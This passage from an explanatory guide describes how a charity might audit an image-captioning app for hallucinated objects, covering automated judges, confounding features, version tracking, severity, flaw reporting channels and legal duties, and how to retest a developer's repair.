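Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge on average, although it did worst on the aerial and satellite images. It was little better than guessing on its own captions, and no judge in the study exceeded 62.2% on them. Better captioning models make fewer but subtler mistakes, so judges are least reliable on the kind of model that people increasingly use. Newer judges may do better, but they will also have to assess captions from newer models.

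*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that an auditor can reuse a judge's error rates measured on one captioning model for another only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both. In the table, the rates clearly differ between models.

The judges had particular trouble with counts and with which way things face. They also gave higher scores to sentences near the beginning of a caption, whether true or not. Averaging the scores of two comparably good judges usually improved the results.

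*DetailVerifyBench* tested models on a harder task, marking the exact words that were wrong in long captions by Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.07 on real errors and 0.45 on errors that another model had planted in corrected captions. The best score on real errors was 0.13. Deciding whether one sentence about a handbag is true is easier, so these scores don't show that judges would fail at it. The models ranked similarly on real and planted errors, so an auditor could use planted errors to choose a judge, but the gap in scores means they can't be used to estimate how many real errors it will miss.

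Wang and colleagues also found that models tend to overlook a false statement about something that usually belongs in the scene. When a caption wrongly included the Safari icon in the row of icons on a Mac screen, most models didn't notice. A judge might accept a false mention of a handbag near a bus for the same reason. Under the assumptions in the bottom row of the earlier table, this would make a true ratio of 13.6 look like 5.0.

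Audits that use several automated judges still need people. Hu and colleagues' two judges agreed closely with human labels on 347 decisions (kappa 0.89 and 0.92), but the researchers supplied those labels themselves, and they warn that both judges may have the same blind spots.

### Ruling out other features

Even if the counts are correct, the bus may not be the best description of when the error occurs. Bus photographs often show people waiting, so the charity sorts the same 2,000 photographs by that too:

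| Photographs | People waiting | Nobody waiting | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a bus | 39 errors in 300 (13%) | 1 in 100 (1%) | 40 in 400 (10%) |
| Without a bus | 26 errors in 200 (13%) | 6 in 1,400 (0.4%) | 32 in 1,600 (2%) |

In images of people waiting, 13% of the app's captions mention a handbag that isn't there, whether or not the image shows a bus. The bus pattern is real in that buses predict the error, but "people waiting" describes it much better. That description also covers the 26 errors at places such as taxi ranks and railway platforms, which a warning about buses would miss.

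The charity can do this only for features it thinks of, and each new division leaves fewer errors in each group. It can conclude almost nothing about empty buses from the single error in bus photographs with nobody waiting. If two features nearly always occur together, the charity could look for photographs with only one of them, or edit one out. It found its new explanation by searching, so it should also test that explanation on another set of photographs.

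### Repeating the test with other instructions and runs

So far, the charity has captioned each photograph once. An error rate of 10% could mean that the model always reports a false handbag in 40 of the 400 bus photographs, or that it does so about a tenth of the time in every one. Captioning each photograph five times would distinguish these cases. This gives 10,000 captions but still only 2,000 photographs, so the charity should calculate its interval by photograph, or the interval will be too narrow.

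The wording of the instruction can matter just as much, partly because it affects the caption's length. Hu and colleagues divided long captions into quarters and found that statements contradicting the reference were more common in the middle two quarters than in the first. The difference averaged 10 percentage points across six models and was 22 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The charity should test the instructions its members use, such as requests for one sentence or a full description, and "What is in front of me?" If the false handbags appear only in full descriptions, the finding should include that condition. People should also check a sample of the short captions, because a judge that favours opening sentences could make short captions look more accurate than they are.

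### Recording the version and date

A company can change a commercial service without renaming it or telling its users. It might replace the model, rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each photograph, or shrink images differently.

Such a change can create a false pattern within a single audit. If the charity captions all the bus photographs on Monday and the others on Friday, an update on Wednesday could produce a difference unrelated to buses. Sending the photographs in random order prevents this.

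Updates also make it hard to interpret a failed replication. Suppose another group tests the app three months later and finds false handbags in 4% of bus captions instead of 10%. The service may have improved, the group's photographs may be easier to caption, or the charity may have made a mistake. Without the old version, nobody can test these explanations directly.

To detect changes in the captioning service, the charity can caption a fixed sample of 200 photographs several times at the start of the audit, at the end and every month afterwards. If the captions differ more from one session to the next than they usually do between repeated runs, the service has probably changed. The sample can't show what changed, and it may miss an update that affects only unusual images.

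Along with the version, instruction, settings and date, the charity should keep every caption and every photograph as it was sent. Others can then check whether the captions contained the errors and recalculate the ratio, even if they can't reproduce the captions. The same applies to a commercial judge. Crayton treats any change to the scoring system as a reason to validate it again.

### Judging severity separately

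None of these checks shows how much an error matters. A risk ratio of 5 can describe a nuisance or a danger, so the charity needs a separate assessment of what could happen to someone who believes the caption. Three confirmed patterns might look like this:

| Error | Photographs with the feature | Error rate in those photographs | Errors per 10,000 photographs | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
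| False handbag where a bus is visible | 5% | 10% | 50 | Somebody looks for a lost bag |
| Wrong dose on a curved medicine bottle | 1% | 8% | 8 | Somebody takes too much medicine |
| Missing notice that a bus stop is closed | 0.2% | 40% | 8 | Somebody waits for a bus that won't come |

Reporting frequency and severity separately is clearer because readers can see the choice between them. Ranking by frequency alone puts the handbag error first, though few people would fix it before the dose error. Multiplying frequency by a severity score makes the order depend on how many nonexistent handbags are counted as equal to one overdose.

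People who rely on the captions should rate how severe each error is, preferably before they know how common it is, so that a high count doesn't make a trivial error look serious. Severity also depends on the setting, because a false report is much more dangerous when nobody reviews it. Varma and colleagues suggest that doctors who know a model wrongly reports enlarged hearts in patients with pacemakers could review those reports by hand.

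Severity also affects how much evidence the charity should wait for. It can collect another thousand photographs before deciding whether the app describes handbags that aren't there. But if the readers have confirmed three wrong doses on 40 medicine bottles, the charity should tell members straight away, even though the interval will be wide and the cause uncertain.

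## Reporting errors to developers and testing the repair

Warning members about wrong doses protects them, but the app will keep misreading labels for other users until somebody repairs it. The charity may not know whom to tell, because a captioning app can combine one company's software with another company's model, which may have been trained on captions that a third group collected.

### Who can act on an error

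The company that runs the app can usually act fastest. It can rewrite the hidden instruction sent with each photograph, ask for shorter captions, switch to another model or warn its users. None of this changes the original model, so other apps that use it will still mention handbags that aren't there.

The model's developer can retrain it, which could remove the error from every app that adopts the new version. Retraining doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded, however. Anyone who has downloaded LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, will still have a version that reports nonexistent handbags, even if its developers release a corrected one.

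The maintainers of a training dataset can correct its captions. For example, the maintainers of ShareGPT4V could delete the sentences Varma and colleagues found that describe nonexistent printers. This would help people who train new models on the corrected dataset, but not people who use models trained on the old one.

A report to one of these three may not reach anyone else. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. If the app company doesn't say which model it uses, an outsider such as the charity can't write to the model's developer directly.

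### Proposals borrowed from software security

People who find security holes in software have long had standard ways to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI needs something similar. It proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that legally protect researchers and cover more than security flaws, and better ways to pass reports on to everyone affected.

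In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel say a flaw report should identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the report should also state how often it occurs. The frequency is essential for captioning errors. If a model mentions a nonexistent handbag in 10% of bus photographs, a developer who tests five such photographs once each has a 59% chance of not seeing the error and may close the report.

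Longpre and Appel want companies to accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security, allow anonymous reports, and stay in touch with the reporter while reproducing and repairing the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which makes this difficult.

Legal protection matters because some companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". An auditor whose script sends 10,000 photographs to an app might break such a rule, while someone who takes pictures by hand probably wouldn't. Under a safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its published rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that the protection should also cover account bans, which could end an audit early.

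In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets describe their company's efforts to get the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for good-faith security research to AI research. The legal risk to researchers is real, but HackerOne also has a commercial interest in the idea because it runs reporting programmes for other companies.

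The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive flaw reports and pass them to dataset providers, model developers, app developers, hosting services and government agencies. It would inform the public after a delay. If the charity reported the false handbags to such a centre, the centre could alert the developers of all the apps that use the same model. The charity can't do this itself without a list of those apps.

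These proposals come from a position paper and have not been tested, and the security model fits captioning errors imperfectly. A programmer can often close a security hole by changing a few lines of code, but nobody can trace a captioning model's mentions of handbags to a particular line.

### What companies accept at present

OpenAI gave a similar reason for excluding such errors from its first bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults. When the programme began in 2023, TechTarget quoted OpenAI as saying that safety problems in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A 2024 version of the bounty page directed reports about the model to a feedback form and offered no reward for them. OpenAI also excludes hallucinations from its policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities.

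In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a second bounty for safety problems. It covers AI agents that attackers can hijack, leaks of company secrets and ways around account restrictions. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and if there are separate, practical steps that would repair them. A misread medicine dose might satisfy the first condition, but the second is harder for an auditor with black-box access to meet, because they can't see why the model misreads the label. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whether or how soon it will reply.

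Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 explicitly excludes hallucinations. It asks people to email safety issues and similar concerns about Anthropic's models, with enough detail to replicate them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but the policy contains no such promise for these emails. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also excludes problems with the content of answers, and gives a different email address for safety reports. A separate programme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, is for finding universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects. It does not cover captioning errors, such as mentioning a handbag that is not in the image.

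According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's vulnerability programme also divides reports, accepting those about three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sending complaints about content elsewhere.

An ordinary captioning error earns no reward under the main bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, and whoever reports it may not get a reply. Anthropic's safe harbour may also not cover a captioning audit, because it protects people looking for vulnerabilities under a policy that excludes hallucinations. The charity would do best to start with the app company, asking which model it uses and whether it will forward the report. If the company agrees, the charity should also ask for the date it forwarded the report.

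### FLARE-AI

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built FLARE-AI to let a reporter fill in one form and send it to several recipients. This might help because someone reporting a flaw that affects several companies may otherwise have to complete several forms. The 12 existing systems they surveyed use forms with 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the systems allow anonymous reports.

The FLARE-AI form has eight steps and starts with three yes-or-no questions:

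- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

A "yes" to the last question ends the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine whether the report concerns an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions follow. The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. The optional fields include how common and severe the flaw is, how to reproduce it, whom it affects and whether the reporter plans to publish.

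FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organizations' software can read. The reporter can just download the file, or choose which of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases FLARE-AI should contact. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI suggests contacting its developer. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on its own servers.

Between June and August 2025, 49 experts from 32 organizations commented on early versions of the form. In some sessions, security researchers used it to report real flaws they had already found. They ran into ambiguous terms, missing "unknown" options and file uploads with no space for an explanation, and Longpre and colleagues changed all three. Most fields are optional because people who find flaws wanted a short form, while companies that receive reports wanted more detail.

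The experts also persuaded Longpre and colleagues to ask separately about harm to individuals and harm to society. This distinction is useful for errors such as captions that omit wheelchairs, where most of the harm comes from repetition.

The sessions improved the form, but they don't show that it leads to repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up the response. None of the 32 organizations specializes in disability. The form explains technical terms in hover text, which can be hard to reach with a screen reader. Blind people, who are among those most likely to encounter captioning errors, should test the form too.

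### A report on the false handbags

The charity's report might look like this, using fields adapted from FLARE-AI and mostly the invented figures from the previous section:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Name and email address of the person leading the audit |
| System | Name and version of the app, on an Android phone; model unknown |
| Instruction and settings | "Describe this photo"; default settings |
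| Time and place | United Kingdom, 1 to 14 September 2026 |
| Has harm occurred? | No |
| Could somebody misuse the flaw? | No |
| Child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Observed behaviour | The app mentions a handbag that isn't in the photograph |
| Expected behaviour | The app mentions a handbag only if one is visible |
| Frequency | 40 of 400 photographs with a bus (10%) and 32 of 1,600 without one (2%); risk ratio 5.0, 95% confidence interval 3.2 to 7.9 |
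| Another possible condition | People waiting: 65 of 500 photographs with people waiting (13%) and 7 of 1,500 others (0.5%); not yet tested on new photographs |
| How to reproduce it | Caption each of the 50 attached bus photographs, chosen at random, five times; 26 of the charity's 250 captions contained a false handbag |
| Evidence | Photographs, captions and the decisions of both readers |
| People affected | Blind and low-vision users, who may look for a lost bag |
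| Severity | Low for individuals and for society |
| Cause | Unknown |
| Policy violated | None identified |
| Other recipients | The model's developer, once the app company has named it |
| Plans to publish | After 90 days, with the company's reply |

Because nobody has been harmed and nobody could easily misuse the flaw, FLARE-AI would presumably class this as a hazard.

The charity's report is more useful with the row about people waiting, even though it makes the finding look less certain. If the error occurs wherever people wait, a developer who collects new training pictures of buses will waste the effort. For the same reason, leaving the cause as "unknown" is better than guessing.

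One report that gives an error rate is also more useful than 40 separate complaints. If 40 members each report one false handbag, the company can't tell whether the app made 40 mistakes in 400 captions or in 400,000. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that many near-identical reports could flood a reporting system, so separate complaints may delay the repair.

The charity should get permission from people who are recognizable in the photographs it sends, or choose photographs without them. Blurring the faces instead might change the caption. The charity should also keep most of its photographs to itself, so that it can test the repair on some the developer hasn't seen.

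### When European law requires a report

The error reporting described so far is voluntary. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

The threshold for a serious incident is high. *How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary of the draft guidance by the law firm OlarteMoure, lists death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Another law firm, Jones Walker, gives reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the incident.

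A caption that mentions a nonexistent handbag falls far below this threshold. A misread dose that puts someone in hospital could meet it, but Article 73 would apply only if the app counted as a high-risk system. An app that describes everyday photographs doesn't obviously count as one, though a captioning model inside a medical device might.

The developer of the model may have a separate duty to report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* confirms that the draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover these models. So if an app uses one of them, the model's developer might have to report the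 overdose even if the app company doesn't.

The Commission gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reports that the EU has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This probably delays incident reports about those systems in practice.

Neither duty applies to the charity or helps it much with errors it catches in a test. A company could reasonably argue that a misread label isn't an incident if it harmed nobody.

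### Whether companies respond to an audit

The best-known evidence that companies repair their systems after an outside audit comes from face analysis, not captioning. In 2017, the *Gender Shades* audit tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. It used photographs of members of parliament, fairly evenly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three services made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on the group they handled best.

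The auditors sent their paper to the three companies on December 19, 2017, without company names in it. The *New York Times* named the companies on February 9, 2018. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. The 2018 overall figures for the first three companies in this table follow by subtraction:

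| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

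All three audited companies released new versions, whose error rates for women with darker skin were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so it very probably influenced them.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos has two weaknesses. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Buolamwini and Raji also chose them non-randomly, picking Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit and Amazon because police forces were using its software.

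The companies might also have improved on this particular test more than on faces in general. The auditors hadn't given them the photographs, but the published paper contained enough information to rebuild the set, and IBM tested its new version on a reconstruction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Developers can't assume that a repair for one task will help with another.

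Captioning errors are probably harder to repair than errors in labeling faces. A service that labels faces has two possible answers, and the companies' statements suggest they improved their services largely by adding more varied training pictures. A captioning model has to stop mentioning handbags that aren't in the picture while still mentioning the ones that are.

No developer is known to have received the findings of any captioning audit described so far, repaired the model and let the auditors retest it. Yu and colleagues tested Microsoft's Azure service in two studies about a year apart, but with different methods, so their results can't show whether Microsoft repaired anything. OpenAI heard about hallucinations from the blind people who tested Be My AI, but that was a trial before general release, not an independent audit. Gao and colleagues retrained a model on the failures they had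 found and retested it, but the model was an image classifier and they made the repair themselves.

### Testing a repair

Suppose the app company tells the charity in December that it has fixed the error where captions mention handbags that aren't there. Retesting the app on only the 40 bus photographs that produced the error can be badly misleading. If the app mentions a false handbag about one time in ten for any bus photograph, those 40 will produce only about four errors the second time, even if the company has changed nothing.

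The charity can have the model caption the 40 original photographs several times each before it sends the report, and again after the repair. If the model wrongly mentions a handbag in 100 of 200 captions before the repair and in 8 of 200 afterwards, it has improved on those photographs. But the company may have used the same photographs to make the repair, so the result is only weak evidence that the model has improved on others.

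For that, the charity needs photographs the company has never seen. The best time to collect them is before reporting the error, while the old version still exists. The charity could caption 400 bus photographs in September, keep them private, and caption them again in December. Suppose it finds:

| | No false handbag in December | False handbag in December |
|---|---|---|
| **No false handbag in September** | 355 | 5 |
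| **False handbag in September** | 33 | 7 |

The error rate has fallen from 10% (40 of 400) to 3% (12 of 400). The charity compares only the 38 photographs whose results changed, because the other 362 don't help to show a difference. Of the 38, 33 got better and 5 got worse. If the repair had done nothing, about half should have got better and half worse, and a split at least as uneven as this one would occur by chance only about four times in a million.

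The charity should mix the September and December captions before giving them to the readers, so that they don't know which are new. It should also include photographs without a bus, in case the repaired model now makes the error on photographs of railway platforms and taxi ranks instead.

A company can lower an error rate in ways that don't help anyone. It could filter out the word "handbag" so that the app writes "purse" instead, or make the app decline to describe crowded pictures. IBM's own retest had a similar problem, because it counted only the results in which the system was more than 99% confident. It gave an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin, while Buolamwini and Raji found 16.97%. The charity should therefore count refusals and empty captions separately, and search the captions for other words for bags.

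It should also test photographs with real handbags in them. Suppose the app mentioned 75% of real handbags before the repair and mentions 45% afterwards. If 5% of members' photographs show a bus and 4% show a handbag, then in every 10,000 photographs:

- the app makes 500 × (10% − 3%) = 35 fewer false mentions in bus photographs;
- it misses 400 × (75% − 45%) = 120 more real handbags.

Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake bothers the members more. Someone who uses the app to find things around the house would probably prefer the old version.

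Finally, the repair may have caused an error that has nothing to do with handbags. To check, the charity needs to caption a random sample of ordinary photographs before and after the repair. With 300 photographs, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a new error that occurs in 1% of captions. One example isn't a pattern, but the charity can then look for more like it. With a larger sample, it could repeat the whole search on the new captions, using a method such as Symbal.

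If the repair passes, the charity should find out what the company changed. If the company changed only the app's hidden instruction, the model's developer still needs the report. To get an indication, the charity can try the bus photographs on another app that uses the same model.

### Private notice and public naming

The charity's report gives the company 90 days before publication. Security researchers have good reason for such delays, since revealing a vulnerability before it is repaired can help attackers. This reason has little force for most captioning errors, such as reporting a handbag that isn't in the image, because they would be hard to use in an attack. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to anyone until it gives written permission. If a company asked the same about a misread medicine label, the charity should refuse, because warning its members matters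 more than giving the company time.

The charity still has good reasons to write to the company first. The company may know that the error comes from an old version of the app or from a setting the charity overlooked. It may also show that some of the captions marked as errors are correct. If the charity publicly accuses the company because of an automated judge's mistakes, it will have trouble getting people to read its next report.

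A company that hasn't promised to reply may ignore a private error report. In Stanford HAI's article, Longpre describes researchers who email a developer about flaws and never hear back, and people who post flaws on social media to shame the company. He thinks neither approach ensures a repair.

*Gender Shades* notified the companies privately and then named them publicly, so it can't show which one worked. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. If these periods start with the private notice, as seems likely, all three releases came after the newspaper article, though IBM's came only two weeks after it. IBM must have started work before the article appeared, but it may also have known that publication was coming. Buolamwini and Raji think that naming three competitors at once added to the pressure, because no company wanted to be the only one left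 with the problem.

A small charity usually won't get an article in the *New York Times*, and a caption that mentions a nonexistent handbag is a less powerful story than a system that fails on women with darker skin. But the charity can borrow the idea of comparing competitors by running the same photographs through three apps and publishing the results together. Its members would then know which app reads medicine labels best, even if none of the companies replied.

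For errors that aren't dangerous, a private report with a fixed publication date seems the best compromise. The charity should set the date itself and publish the report then, whether or not the company has answered. The published version should include any reply, any retest results, and enough examples for other people to recognize the error. The charity should keep the reserved photographs private. Once those are on the web, a developer may train on them, deliberately or not, and the charity will have to take new ones.
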